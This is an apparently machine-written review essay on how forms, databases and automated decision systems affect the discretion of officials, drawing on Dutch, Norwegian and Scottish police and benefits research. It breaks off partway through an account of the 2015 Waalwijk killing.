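# Codified information systems and professional discretion, from police work to the oversight of automated decisions

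## Discretion, codified information and human oversight

Officials who deal with the public make decisions that no rulebook settles. A police officer chooses between a warning and an arrest, a social worker judges whether a child is safe at home, and a benefits clerk estimates the income of a shopkeeper who keeps poor accounts. Since the 1960s, public bodies have handled more and more of this work through codified information systems: forms, databases and scoring tools that fix in advance which facts officials record and in which categories. Sociologists and scholars of public administration have studied how these systems affect officials' judgement.

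Their findings now also apply to the people organisations ask to check the output of automated systems, including systems whose workings the checker cannot inspect. Lawmakers count on these people to catch mistakes. Whether they can depends partly on factors the older research has studied for decades, such as how much choice a person keeps once a system has structured the decision, and what that person still knows about the case.

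### Why officials have room to choose

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose between courses of action in a particular case. The American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis gave an early and influential definition in 1969 that counted inaction as a choice. An officer who lets a speeding driver go uses discretion just as much as one who writes a ticket. Goldsmith and Yang (2025) note in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that Davis did not try to sort discretion by task or setting. The political scientist Michael Lipsky tied discretion to a particular group of workers in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980).

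Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats are public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial say over the benefits and penalties they hand out. He argued that their decisions, together with the routines and shortcuts they devise under pressure, in effect become public policy, whatever the legislature wrote. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, trace this power to scarce resources and loose rules. A tax office never has the staff to examine every return in full, so officials have to choose which ones to examine. When a permit holder breaks the fire safety regulations, two officials can disagree about whether the breach is serious enough to revoke the permit, and both stay within the law.

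Police officers meet both conditions, and they also work out of their supervisors' sight. James Q. Wilson wrote in 1968 that policing is peculiar because discretion increases down the hierarchy. Herman Goldstein had earlier exposed the myth that the police enforce every law in full, and described discretion as the freedom not to start criminal proceedings. Stevens, Agnew-Pauley and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Constraint and Subsidiary Discretion*, prefer a wider sense that also covers the freedom to act, since an officer who stops and searches a pedestrian often does so without knowing of any offence. *Beyond the Scope of Managerialism*, an ethnography of patrol officers in a metropolitan force in England and Wales, examines their encounters with people who have mental health issues and finds that both the setting and the task itself limit management control. Social workers are in a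 similar position. The law tends to give them a goal, such as the welfare of a child, and the relevant facts are in homes that managers do not visit.

Both occupations rely on experience-based judgement, which comes from practice, local knowledge and direct contact, and much of it has never been written down. Stevens and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that street-level officers often find this tacit knowledge more credible than the codified knowledge their organisations prefer.

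The criminologists Turner and Rowe (2024), in *Beyond ‘police discretion’*, call the concept of discretion ambiguous, amorphous and redundant for analysis. They say it survives because some people find it convenient and politically expedient. Part of the problem is that the word brings to mind a lone officer who weighs costs and benefits and then chooses. Stevens and colleagues accept much of this criticism and, citing Turner and Rowe, acknowledge that police culture and an officer's own reading of the law both shape the choice.

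Turner and Rowe still use the word "discretion", but they describe it differently. They draw on 354 hours of observation and 21 interviews on stop and search in one English force, and on interviews and focus groups with 221 people in three other force areas about schemes that offer drug offenders education or treatment instead of prosecution. In both settings, ministers and senior officers constrained middle managers, middle managers constrained constables, and people at each level used their own judgement within the limits set by the level above. Other researchers also still use the term. Dangelmaier (2026), in *Doing discretion*, applies it to German traffic stops, and Dhir (2025), in *‘We work in the grey around decision making’*, proposes a narrower variant, "thematic discretion", for cases of image-based sexual abuse among young people. Turner and Rowe's complaint about the term is fair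 when it is used loosely, but has less force against a study that specifies who could have done what, in which case, and what obstacles they faced.

### A student grant at three stages

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe how computers changed the kind of office Lipsky had in mind. Their main example is the Dutch student grant.

In the early decades, the State Student Grants Department was a street-level bureaucracy, in which officials decide in person. An official had to establish whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant. The ministry regarded a grant more as a favour than as a right, and officials had great leeway. Many knew their applicants, because the group stayed much the same from year to year. Some telephoned students to ask how they were doing, or rang the dean about their progress. The same freedom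 allowed officials to give a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

The department brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Even this limited use could leave less room for judgement, because automating one step in a process forces people to standardise the step before it. A computer that prints standard letters needs standard categories of decision. Once those categories exist, officials can assess more cases by a standard method. They then know exactly which facts the method requires, so the organisation can standardise the gathering of facts as well. The growing number of applicants also encouraged standardisation. By the early 1980s, officers could only accept or reject the decision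 that the computer proposed. They remained formally responsible for the assessment, but in practice they pressed a button to accept.

In 1986 a new Student Finance Act specified the assessment in great detail and confirmed the move to the second stage, screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials deal with cases through a computer screen. Clerks typed in the students' forms, and the software calculated and printed the award without further input from them. Only students who lodged a formal objection got a human assessment. Complaints accumulated, and the staff disliked what had become a conveyor-belt job.

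The third stage began with a reorganisation around 1996. Students increasingly entered their own data, and the agency connected its computers to those of other public bodies, so that income data could come from the tax authorities and personal data from the municipalities. The typing clerks started to disappear. In such a system-level bureaucracy, the remaining staff design and maintain the software, manage production, or deal with enquiries and objections. They no longer decide ordinary cases one by one, because the designers have already written the rules for deciding them into the software.

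Those designers make real choices. To turn the Student Finance Act into software, they had to decide what its vaguer terms meant. They coded the rules on travel expenses according to an interpretation that the administrative court did not accept. When a designer misreads a rule, the error affects everyone to whom the rule applies, not just the applicants whose cases one clerk handles.

The trend continued after 2002. Zouridis and colleagues report that in the Dutch child benefit scheme, the computer made 77 per cent of decisions on applications in 2014. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the software had tagged the case as a possible fraud risk or because the case had a foreign element that left gaps in the data. For income tax, the automated share was about 90 per cent of 11 million returns a year. So even where a person still decides, the system has often selected the cases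 that person sees.

Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to what they call decision factories, agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law. A rule of the form "if these conditions hold, pay this amount" is easy to turn into code, unlike a law that lists interests for an official to weigh. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether policing, nursing and teaching would go the same way. The 2020 update still makes no claims about the police or social work, although it notes that police forces already use algorithms to direct officers. Peter Hupe, a scholar of public administration, points out that teachers, nurses and environmental inspectors still do their work face to face. The grant office is therefore a useful comparison for police officers and social workers, but a poor guide to how their work will change. Codification has mostly reached them through what they have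 to write down.

### Reporting formats and two kinds of skill

Richard Ericson and Kevin Haggerty described that route in *Policing the Risk Society* (1997), a study of Canadian police. They found that officers spent much of their time producing information for outside institutions, such as insurers, vehicle licensing authorities, health services and courts. Each institution needs particular facts in a format it can process, and those needs shape the forms that officers fill in. After a road accident, the insurer wants facts that bear on liability, and the licensing authority wants details of the driver and vehicle. Officers supply these largely by ticking boxes and entering codes, and the forms leave little space for a narrative.

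The reporting format filters what officers write after an incident. It also affects their work at the scene, because officers who know the form look for the facts it has room for. Over the years, the organisation accumulates system knowledge, which is information recorded in the categories of its computers, as opposed to what its members know personally. Researchers in the Netherlands and Scotland describe an "abstract police" that increasingly depends on this kind of knowledge. Officers may know a great deal that doesn't fit the form and may share it in conversation, but colleagues on another shift or analysts at headquarters will find only what somebody entered.

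*A Matter of Facts* (Flinterud, Lundgaard and colleagues, 2025) places Ericson and Haggerty's claim that police officers have become knowledge workers within a longer line of research on police technology. It focuses on how uncertain information comes to be treated as fact. In a Norwegian emergency control room, an operator takes an often confused call and logs it in software that reduces the situation to something others can act on. People then reuse such data for purposes its collectors did not intend, and reinterpret it as they do so. Lundgaard and a colleague have compared police intelligence work to a game of Chinese whispers. A reader who never heard the call has little way to tell how doubtful the information was, and storing it in a database does not make it more accurate.

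That reader also needs a different skill from the person who took the call or went to the scene. Shoshana Zuboff described the difference in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), drawing partly on pulp mills that were moving their operators into computerised control rooms. The older operators judged the process by touch, smell and sound. Zuboff called this action-centred skill. Workers exercise it while acting, in a particular place, and can seldom put all of it into words. In the control room, the same people had to work out the state of the plant from figures on a screen. This took what she called intellective skill, the ability to reason from data, which requires some theory of what the data stand for.

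Zuboff also saw gains. Computers that run a process generate a record of it, which she called "informating", and operators who learned to read that record could understand the whole plant better than before. This depended largely on whether managers gave them training and access. The same record let managers watch the operators more closely. Her study of the mills still points to a problem for anyone who supervises through a screen. Newcomers who have only ever seen figures cannot check them against a memory of the physical process, as experienced operators could.

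### What happens to discretion

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, Buffat (2015) reviewed the research on new technology at the front line and found two opposing theses. The curtailment thesis is that technology reduces or removes frontline workers' discretion. The enablement thesis is that it gives workers and citizens additional resources for action.

The student grant is the obvious example of information systems curtailing discretion, but several studies describe officials who found ways around their systems or ways to use them. Although Dutch inspectors had less leeway once computers structured their enforcement work, Zouridis and colleagues cite research in which these inspectors protected their remaining leeway by behaving strategically. Officials in legally complicated fields can still choose how to enter a case, and those who know how the software treats each entry can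 steer the result. Jorna and Wagenaar's study of Dutch subsidy allocation found that the monitoring system recorded officials' decisions but not how much discretion went into them. This finding supports the view that discretion survives, though it is a problem for anyone who wants to supervise that discretion, because the records make the work look more rule-bound than it is.

Officials also defend discretion for reasons other than the needs of the case. For *Digital Discretion Acceptance and Impact in Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Busch (2019) interviewed Norwegian judges, tax caseworkers and policymakers, then surveyed 125 frontline officials. The judges and caseworkers said they needed discretion where information was uncertain, the consequences severe or the legislation complex. In the survey, however, professional identity best explained how important respondents thought discretion was,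 ahead of the complexity of their decisions. An official's insistence that a case needs human judgement is therefore some evidence about the official as well as the case. The survey measured attitudes, so it cannot show whether the officials' judgement was good.

Goldsmith and Yang find support in the literature for both of Buffat's theses, with the outcome depending heavily on the task. They think artificial intelligence redistributes discretion across the levels of an institution. Bovens and Zouridis had said something similar about designers, and later Dutch work identifies other staff with discretion. At the agency that collects Dutch traffic fines, a small group of software developers works in a separate building nearby and is free to think up changes to the system. Data analysts at the tax administration look for patterns that suggest fraud, or for ways to nudge taxpayers. These specialists,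 who never see an individual case, have wide latitude in practice, although a minister or senior manager must still formally approve each new application.

Discretion also has serious drawbacks. The department whose officials telephoned students to see how they were getting on also cut a girl's grant because she could sew. The police record is more serious. Suspicion of drug possession is the stated reason for most stops and searches in England and Wales, and Stevens and colleagues cite a police inspectorate's 2021 finding that nearly one in five of these drug searches had no reasonable grounds. Drug searches also account for much of the disproportionate policing of Black people. Until the 1980s, officers could search on mere suspicion under an old vagrancy law. Lord Scarman's official inquiry counted this practice among the causes of the 1981 Brixton riots, and the Police and Criminal Evidence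 Act 1984 then restricted police powers. Codification was part of the remedy, and an inspectorate can count unjustified searches only because officers have to write down their grounds.

Two further arguments favour codification. The first is that discretion makes officials harder to hold to account. Goldsmith and Yang explain that audits and performance reviews rely on standard processes, and that decisions officials tailor to each case are hard to compare. The second is that codified decisions may be better. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system, a program that applies legal rules to the facts of a case, supported the whole decision. Legal quality is narrower than fairness, since an official can apply a harsh rule correctly. But applicants have a right to legally correct decisions,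 and under the old grant system they could not count on getting them.

Automated decisions can also be too inflexible, a problem Bovens and Zouridis call digital rigidity. Under the older Dutch procedure, a driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing might get his speeding fine reduced. The automated procedure imposed a fixed fine regardless of circumstances, and neither the law nor the collection agency provided a way to make an exception. Treating unlike cases alike is also arbitrary, and removing a biased clerk leaves in place any bias in the data or the rule. Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses, citizen panels to review the system, and public access to the decision rules, so that people can raise facts the designers did not foresee. Whether rigid rules do more damage than officials with discretion depends on the field, and the answer may differ between student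 grants and child protection.

### The person who checks

A hardship clause works only if a person can review the case and depart from the system's output. Human oversight, the general form of this arrangement, is the duty or practice of having a person check an automated system's output, with power to change or stop it. A decision that departs from the output is an override. The grant officer of the early 1980s, with his button, was already an overseer in this sense.

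His situation makes automation bias more likely, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking. Psychologists who studied pilots with automated cockpits distinguish errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because no alarm went off. Agreeing with a machine is a sign of this bias only when the person has not checked the output properly. There is a hint of the bias in Groothuis and Svensson's Dutch study, where most errors occurred when the expert system supported only part of the decision, and the civil servants relied on it too heavily in those cases. This led Bovens and Zouridis to suggest, in a footnote, that the screen-level bureaucracy may be the worst of their three arrangements from a constitutional point of view. Their suggestion is awkward for advocates of human oversight, which usually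 means pairing a person with a partial system.

Checking is harder still if the overseer cannot learn how the system reached its output. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine ‘Thinks’* (2016), separates three sources of this opacity:

- Secrecy. A company or a public body keeps the workings to itself, to protect a product or to stop people from gaming the system. Disclosure would cure this.
- Lack of training. The code may be open to inspection, but most people cannot read code. Education helps, as does an expert who can read it on the overseer's behalf.
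- Complexity. A machine-learning model derives its own rules from large amounts of data, and the result may follow no line of reasoning that a person could retrace, even with full access and a degree in the subject.

Conventional software that uses no machine learning can also be opaque to the people who maintain it. Zouridis and colleagues found that in the Dutch child benefit and tax systems, even the IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the surrounding process, because programmers had been adding to the software for years.

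Most of the literature speaks of discretion as a single quantity that goes up, goes down or moves elsewhere. This hides differences that matter for overseers, and it is more useful to separate four things that a professional can lose:

- Authority to decide otherwise: the formal power to depart from what the system proposes.
- Practical room to do so: enough time, enough information about the case, and enough safety from blame if the departure turns out badly.
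- Skill: the ability to reach a sound judgement without the system. Deskilling is the loss of such an ability through lack of practice, or through the division of a job into prescribed steps.
- Standing: the weight that colleagues, managers and courts give to what the professional knows, when it conflicts with what the system holds.

A professional can lose one of these without losing the others. The grant officer of 1983 kept his authority, since he could still reject the computer's proposal, but he had lost most of his practical freedom to decide. A veteran constable may keep both, along with an excellent knowledge of her district, but nobody at headquarters will act on what she knows until it appears in the database. The remedies also differ, since one sentence of law can restore authority but not a skill that people have stopped practising.

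The separation also shows why the experience of overseers may differ from that of the police officers and social workers, who had discretion before the system arrived. Many overseers hold posts that exist only because the system does, so they may have had little discretion to lose, and some may have gained authority that nobody held before. Others are experienced professionals who now handle their cases through a tool their employer introduced. An observer can learn little from the override rate alone, because a low rate is consistent with an accurate system, an inattentive overseer, or an attentive one who fears the consequences of being wrong. The legal scholar Riikka Koulu has argued that a duty of oversight may speed the loss of discretion. The question is therefore whether people who oversee automated systems lose authority, practical room, skill or standing, as other professionals are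 said to have done under codified information systems, and whether opacity makes any of those losses worse.

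## Norway: intelligence databases and police officers' own knowledge

In 2014, the Norwegian police adopted a national strategy of intelligence-led policing, in which recorded and analysed data determine officers' priorities and tasks. The National Police Directorate issued an Intelligence Doctrine that year on how officers should collect information, analysts process it and managers use it. The police had faced criticism after the 2011 terrorist attack, and soon after the doctrine was issued, a reform began that merged 27 police districts into 12. Gundhus, Skjevrak and Wathne (2023), in *We Will Always Be Better Than a Spreadsheet*, describe the strategy's aim as moving discretionary decisions from individual officers to management.

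### How a note becomes a task

Most intelligence goes into Indicia, a crime intelligence register launched in 2006. Officers enter details of offenders and their associates, and of people they believe are likely to commit crimes. They can also use Indicia to search the other police registers, but must log in to the relevant register to read more about what they find. Intelligence work is meant to follow the intelligence cycle, which Gundhus and Lundgaard, in *Intelligence*, divide into planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. They note that agencies still use this model, although critics find it too simple.

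Gundhus, Skjevrak and Wathne (2025), in *Negotiating digital traces*, studied the process in two police districts, which they call South and Central to protect the participants. In South they interviewed 21 officers and spent 50 hours with patrols. The district was carrying out what the police call a KUBA intervention, short for knowledge-based policing. A patrol's visit to a troublesome area goes through these steps:

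1. Managers say what they need to know, for instance where disorder is getting worse.
2. Patrol officers record what they see and hear in the police registers, often from the car.
3. Analysts search the registers, copy the data they select into Excel, sort it by hand, load it into a program that charts the connections, and write a report.
4. A group of managers from patrol, investigation and crime prevention meets with the chief of police, chooses measures on the basis of the report and makes someone responsible for each.
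5. The control room weighs the planned measures against the incidents coming in, and sends a car.
6. The officers make the visit and record it, which gives the analysts material for the next round. One patrol officer said the rounds change three or four times a year.

A constable who knew the area well could do most of this in her head. She would notice the trouble, decide to go back, and see for herself whether it had helped.

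### Taylor's principles in a police district

In *From discretion to standardization* (published online in 2021 and in print in 2022), Gundhus, Talberg and Wathne argue that digital police work has revived an old theory of factory management.

The theory comes from Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who published *The Principles of Scientific Management* in 1911. Taylor thought that workers relied on inherited rules of thumb and worked more slowly than they could. He wanted managers to study each job, often with a stopwatch, and find the best way to do each part of it. They would then choose and train workers for that method and give them written instructions, while a separate office did the planning. He also wanted managers to collect workers' traditional knowledge and turn it into rules, so that a firm depended less on what individual workers knew. *Reforming the Norwegian Police*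 associates Taylorism with the belief that people are naturally lazy and avoid responsibility, so managers have to control and direct them.

Gundhus, Talberg and Wathne find more division of labour, specialisation and standardisation in the Norwegian police, and a focus on measurable, efficient processes. They call the result digitalised neo-Taylorism. The patrol visit fits this description fairly well, since analysts specialise in the registers, managers specialise in priorities, and the officers in the car carry out a plan that other people made. In focus groups for the 2023 article by Gundhus and colleagues, patrol officers worried that they would end up only collecting data that specialist units had ordered, with no chance to look around for themselves.

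But Taylor's planners studied a job closely before they reorganised it. Patrol officers in South complained that the analysts' reports lacked local knowledge, and a local analyst told Gundhus and colleagues that the central unit rarely asked for any. Taylor's instructions were also far more exact than a KUBA plan, which can assign a car to a particular street but cannot specify what officers should say to a frightened shopkeeper there.

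The evidence for neo-Taylorism comes from two surveys, each taken at a single point in time, and from focus-group and individual interviews with 40 officers. These officers felt more controlled in which tasks they performed and how they carried them out. Gundhus, Talberg and Wathne conclude that police discretion has become more standardised, constrained and detached from its context, with implications for deskilling.

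Officers can reliably report whether they receive more orders than before and whether they spend more time writing. They are less reliable on whether their decisions have changed, since they don't record what they would have decided under the old arrangements. The study has no measure of decisions before and after the change, so it cannot show that officers now treat similar cases more alike or that they have lost skills. Busch's link between professional identity and support for discretion is another reason for caution, because people who value discretion highly may be quick to report its loss.

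A better test would compare how officers handled similar incidents before and after their district adopted the doctrine. It would still be hard to isolate the effect of the databases, because the same reform also merged the districts, strengthened the control rooms and redefined crime control as the core duty of the police. Any of these changes could reduce a constable's discretion.

### Knowledge that stays out of the database

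The Norwegian research offers better evidence on the narrower question of whose knowledge counts once an organisation relies on its records. For the 2023 article, Gundhus and colleagues studied crime prevention in Oslo South, a deprived area with extra police funding. They interviewed seven leaders and spent about 32 hours with patrols in 2019 and 2020. They also used material from earlier focus groups with 24 patrol officers and investigators and earlier interviews with 16 managers. The neo-Taylorism study also had 40 participants, and the two articles share a research grant, so some of the interviews may be the same.

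Crime prevention officers get to know young people over months or years, and many of their conversations have nothing to do with crime. Indicia is poorly suited to recording these conversations because entries must have a link to crime. The officers also fear that an entry will mark a teenager as a criminal. One officer said he would not register a conversation with a boy who only needed half an hour of an adult's attention. He estimated that officers record a little less than half of such talks.

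As a result, analysts can find teenagers who have already been in trouble, but prevention officers also want to reach those who have not yet come to police attention. One officer said that only about half of the information behind his unit's decisions came from police registers, and the rest came from schools, outreach workers and the childcare service. Some prevention officers asked for a separate system designed for their work, so they objected to the categories in Indicia as well as to record-keeping itself.

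Analysts leave out unrecorded knowledge because, as an intelligence manager in South told Gundhus and colleagues, "if something does not exist in writing, then it just does not exist". He gave the example of a village officer who knows that a certain person is not dangerous but has never written it down. The analysts at headquarters may not use that knowledge in their assessment, even when it would count in the person's favour.

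Similarly, in Central, intelligence analysts took over the task of picking out young people for early intervention from crime prevention officers. Officers who had spent 15 years in the same area thought they could judge better than "cold computers" which children were in trouble. According to a colleague, many of them felt they no longer had any value. He had told them that if they entered what they knew in Indicia, it would appear in the next report and make their work visible, but they did not want to. Their refusal therefore contributed to their loss of standing, though they might answer that the entries would have left out what made their knowledge useful.

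Records can also hide a judgement that an officer has already made. *Machineries of Knowledge Construction* (Flinterud and Lundgaard, 2024) examines PO, the system Norwegian control rooms use to log calls and dispatch patrols. PO dates from the early 1990s and has a 215-page manual. For every call, the operator must choose an incident type and a priority from fixed lists. Operators can also enter free text, but PO does not sort it, so colleagues see the category first. The log also does not separate what the caller said from the operator's interpretation.

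Flinterud and Lundgaard describe a call in which a woman complained that her neighbour's chainsaw was disturbing her children's naps. When she asked him to be considerate, he told her off with the saw still running in his hands. Her voice shook as she told the operator this. The operator chose the category "noise", gave the call a low priority and wrote down very little. No patrol went, because daytime noise is not a police matter. A patrol probably would have gone if the operator had chosen "threatening behaviour".

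The operator made that decision, not PO, and he may have used his discretion badly. But the log gave his colleagues almost no reason to doubt the category, so none of them questioned it. Someone who had heard the woman's voice might have objected. Flinterud and Lundgaard "interviewed" PO and Twitter by working through 28 questions about each system in a spreadsheet, and they drew on their own earlier research, including Lundgaard's fieldwork in control rooms. This method shows what the screens allow and encourage, but not how often operators misfile a call.

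### Workarounds and an abandoned platform

Managers never fully controlled how officers used these systems. A crime prevention leader in Oslo South recalled that his only training came when someone put the doctrine on his desk and told him to read it if he had time. Officers there said they had considerable discretion in how they used intelligence. In their 2025 article on the two districts, Gundhus and colleagues similarly concluded that officers did not necessarily use recorded data as set out in the doctrine, and that some ignored or resisted it.

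The simplest way to resist was to write little. One patrol officer in South guessed that 20 to 30 per cent of officers wrote 90 per cent of the entries in Indicia. Analysts asked for particular kinds of information, but one complained that officers tended to enter whatever they happened to come across. Patrol officers who found the finished reports too general searched the registers themselves.

Prevention officers in Oslo South shared information outside the official systems, on the encrypted messaging app Signal, and off-duty colleagues joined in. After one disturbance, they circulated pictures of young people from a shop's surveillance video to find out whether anyone knew them. Managers later stopped this kind of sharing, and an officer conceded that it had been illegal. He now had to go back to the car to look at pictures in the case file, which took longer. The app had preserved officers'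 freedom to work as they liked, but it had also put images of children on their phones, outside the official record.

Analysts rely on judgement more than the doctrine's language of objectivity suggests. They decide which data to extract and how to clean it. One analyst in Central said that he relied on data because gut feeling was subjective, then admitted that his gut feeling about whom to look at was often right. He also described sending prevention officers a list of young people and being told that ten were unsuitable, which in effect overrode his selection. He did not always learn why, and without a reason he could not tell whether his selection had been poor or the officers had dismissed a warning they should have heeded.

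The two groups can sort out such disagreements when they meet. Gundhus and Skjevrak, in *Discretion and net-widening*, summarise field studies of early intervention in which analysts and prevention officers chose candidates together over several meetings. The analysts' own assessment of risk mattered more than the software's scores, and they cared more about what a young person had done than about family background. As the discussions went on, the police changed how they described the young people and became warier of their data, which took little account of young people's resilience. They no longer thought the data solid enough to justify police action. The experienced officers had lost sole control of the choice, but a second professional could now question it. The arrangement also brought more young people to police attention, because each report turned up names in the database that nobody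 had been looking for.

In 2016 the police signed a contract for Gotham, a platform from the American company Palantir that combines data from separate databases. It was due in 2018, but in February 2020 the Police Directorate announced the end of the project, after spending about 100 million kroner for nothing. *Resistance to platformization* (2024), which draws on documents and interviews with managers and officers involved, attributes the failure partly to a clash between the platform's way of organising work and the established claims of professionals and bureaucrats. The platform threatened existing power structures, and competition between old and new suppliers added to the difficulties.

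Gotham's failure was not a victory for the constable's judgement, because the system also threatened managers' power and the police kept Indicia. Professional resistance may have helped to end the police project, but it does not reliably stop such systems, and the failure was not typical of Palantir's business in the region. The Danish police turned to Palantir for a data platform named POL-INTEL, as Karlsson (2024) describes in *The Digital Leviathan*. Norway's customs service signed with the company in 2017 and has since extended the contract, according to The Barents Observer's *Norwegian Customs extends Palantir contract despite growing scrutiny*.

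### What managers gain

Managers have good reasons to want officers' knowledge in a database. Some of the older prevention officers in Central kept their notes in binders or in folders on their own computers. When such an officer retires, her successor may have to start again. Private notes are also hard for others to scrutinize, and a teenager whom one officer has wrongly written off has little chance of finding out. OsloMet, the university where Skjevrak is preparing her doctorate, describes this kind of prevention work as historically unstructured, with few legal restrictions in practice even though the measures can be intrusive. Supporters of standard methods, such as the SARA:SV checklist for assessing the risk of future violence by a partner, hope to reduce bias and arbitrariness. According to OsloMet, the police do not use such tools adequately.

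Some prevention officers saw advantages in the data system. One told Gundhus and colleagues that it probably offered a more neutral starting point for work with young people. He also thought his unit could learn from the analysts' use of research on risk factors, which might reveal something the officers had missed. But he still wanted to ring a family's doorbell because someone who knew the child was worried, rather than because of a spreadsheet.

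Written records also make it easier to hold officers to account, as with the English drug searches, and an outside body can check them for patterns by race, class or neighbourhood. But the Norwegian studies did not measure whether decisions became more consistent or less biased, and the case against codification in Norway also lacks such measurements.

Officers' own accounts give some grounds for doubting the quality of the records. One officer in the 2025 study said that if he happened to deal with a youth conflict in a shopping centre, his note could make it "true" that there was always trouble there. An officer who wrote a report at the end of the evening would probably include only the bad moments. Gundhus and Lundgaard warn that intelligence products can look more certain than they are, because gaps and ambiguities become less visible when analysts pass them on.

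Police attention to particular people can also escalate. An intelligence manager in Oslo South described how two brothers came up at every meeting, until every patrol was driving past the places where they lived and spent their time. He compared it to the hunt for Osama bin Laden and wanted managers to control more tightly how intelligence turned into action. This is a fair argument for central direction, because the officers' freedom to act on the information had made the problem worse.

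When police work is directed centrally, documentation can protect an official who followed the procedure but missed something a colleague could have told him. A patrol manager in South said that analysts were poor at finding colleagues with local knowledge, but that anyone who followed the rulebook was "in the clear".

Secrecy, the simplest of Burrell's three sources of opacity, is a further problem for patrol officers. Intelligence staff share information on a need-to-know basis and worry about leaks after a report on criminal gangs reached the media. Officers in the focus groups said they often could not explain an identity check to the person they had stopped, because they did not know where the information came from. An officer can still let the person go, but she has little basis for judging whether the stop was justified.

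## The Netherlands and Scotland: national police systems and local knowledge

In 2013, the Netherlands and Scotland each merged their regional police forces into a single national force, mainly to deal better with crime that crosses regional borders. Unlike Norway's prevention officers, who chose to keep some of what they knew out of the database, many Dutch and Scottish officers wanted to share information with a colleague but no longer knew whom to call after the merger.

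Terpstra, Fyfe and Salet (2019), in *The Abstract Police*, argue that the mergers produced a different kind of organisation, the "abstract police". Its members deal with one another and with the public more formally and less in person, and they depend less on personal knowledge and more on system knowledge. "Abstract" describes work that has lost its local, face-to-face setting. Officers in such a force can still deal with the problems of one village, but they rely more on records and general procedures than on people who know the place.

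*Abstract police organisations* (Terpstra, Salet and Fyfe, 2022) reports that a Dutch local team had 30 to 40 members before the change and may now have between 90 and 220. The planners knew that officers liked to work in small groups with permanent colleagues and allowed for such groups within the large teams, but these existed largely on paper. Many officers no longer knew everyone on their own team.

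### Asking a colleague for help

When a Dutch community officer, who looks after a particular neighbourhood, needed help from a patrol, he used to ask whoever was in the canteen. Now he enters a "neighbourhood assignment" in a computer program, in a set format. A coordinating officer decides whether to give it to a patrol, and any feedback comes back through the same program. The community officer therefore has less chance to explain what worries him, and the patrol has less chance to ask what to look for.

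Terpstra and colleagues also describe a patrol officer who visited two elderly people after a burglary. He wanted forensic specialists to come and apologised for not being able to ring them. Back in the car he explained that he did not even have their number. He had to finish his report on the computer, which would send it to the forensic department, where someone would decide whether to take the case. He could not tell the victims what would happen next. He could still request the specialists, but in practice he could no longer argue for a visit.

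Information can also fail to pass down to patrol officers. A community officer in a rural team arranged an emergency button for a woman who felt threatened. Patrol officers needed to know about the button in case she pressed it. A central information unit was supposed to include it in the team's briefing, but it did not appear there for many days. The community officer suspected that the unit did not understand what such threats meant in a small community.

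In Scotland, officers used to telephone a specialist, often someone they knew. After the merger, they might have to send an electronic form to another department, where a stranger decided. Yet people at local level generally thought the reform had largely achieved its aim of more equal access to specialist help. A form may work better than personal favours for officers who don't know the right people.

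In the best-known of these examples, a Dutch control centre received a call about a man walking through a remote village with a gun. Under the new procedure, command passed automatically to a senior chief in a city 60 kilometres away. He sent three local patrol officers with strict orders to wait outside the village for a heavily armed unit, which would take at least half an hour to arrive. Curious and uneasy villagers began to gather around the police cars. Eventually the most experienced officer walked alone to the man's farmhouse, opened the back door and called out. The farmer offered him coffee. According to the officer, the farmer had been using the gun to scare crows, as every farmer in the region did.

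The chief later seemed to accept that he had overreacted, but he defended the procedure as the way things were done in the city. His defence had some merit, because the officer had disobeyed an order meant to protect him and would have looked reckless if the man had been dangerous. Terpstra first published the case in a study of how rural officers build a professional identity by telling stories, and officers are more likely to tell stories in which local knowledge proves right. The case also has little to do with computers, since the chief lacked local knowledge because he worked far away. The officer's skill and willingness to use his own judgement had survived the reform.

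### Petty crime in one large room

Records played a larger part in ASAP ("As Soon As Possible"), a scheme the Dutch authorities introduced in 2011 to process common offences faster. Police, prosecutors, probation staff, victim support and child welfare workers share an office and settle cases from a region of 1.1 to 3.1 million people. Before ASAP, local officers discussed petty offenders with partner agencies they knew, and in many places a prosecution service representative worked at the police station two or three days a week.

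Local officers no longer take part in these decisions. A police officer works at the ASAP unit but usually knows little about the suspect's or victim's circumstances beyond what the computer systems contain, so the unit tends to decide without direct information about the people involved or the background to the offence.

In late 2014, two of the researchers asked a victim support officer there to explain her job, and she could do so only by showing them her screen. For each case she opened a file, ticked boxes to answer questions about the victim's losses and possible compensation, and sent the file on. When they asked how victims experienced her work, the question surprised her; she had never met a victim. Terpstra and colleagues trace the idea of the abstract police partly to this conversation. It shows how distant the work had become from victims, but not whether they received less compensation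 or waited longer for it.

Some local officers worked around the procedure by telephoning the ASAP unit with information about a suspect, or by trying informally to persuade the unit of their own view, although nobody considered this part of their job. Their experience-based judgement could still affect a decision, but only if they made the effort and someone in the unit listened. This remedy is fragile, and it is uneven because a suspect whose local officer calls gets a fuller hearing than one whose officer does not. The call may also harm the suspect, and a defence lawyer will find it harder to challenge an informal remark than a written record.

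### The killing in Waalwijk

Linda van der Giesen, a 28-year-old nurse, told the police in the summer of 2015 that an ex-partner was stalking and threatening her. On 10 August he shot her dead in the car park of the hospital in Waalwijk where she worked. The regional authorities asked an independent committee to review the police's reconstruction of events. Commissie Eenhoorn's *Conclusies en aanbevelingen Onderzoeksrapport TweeSteden* (2016) shows how the warning weakened as her complaint moved from one person to the next.

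Two members of the telephone staff spoke to her on 28 and 29 July, for more than 50 minutes in all. They thought the case was complicated, so they extended the usual one-hour appointment, first to two hours and then to three. On 30 July an officer listened to her for three and a half hours and wrote a one-page report. It described threats and intimidation but left out the gun she had mentioned on the telephone. He coded the case as domestic violence, with stalking as the offence, and saw no "concrete threat", without giving his reasons.

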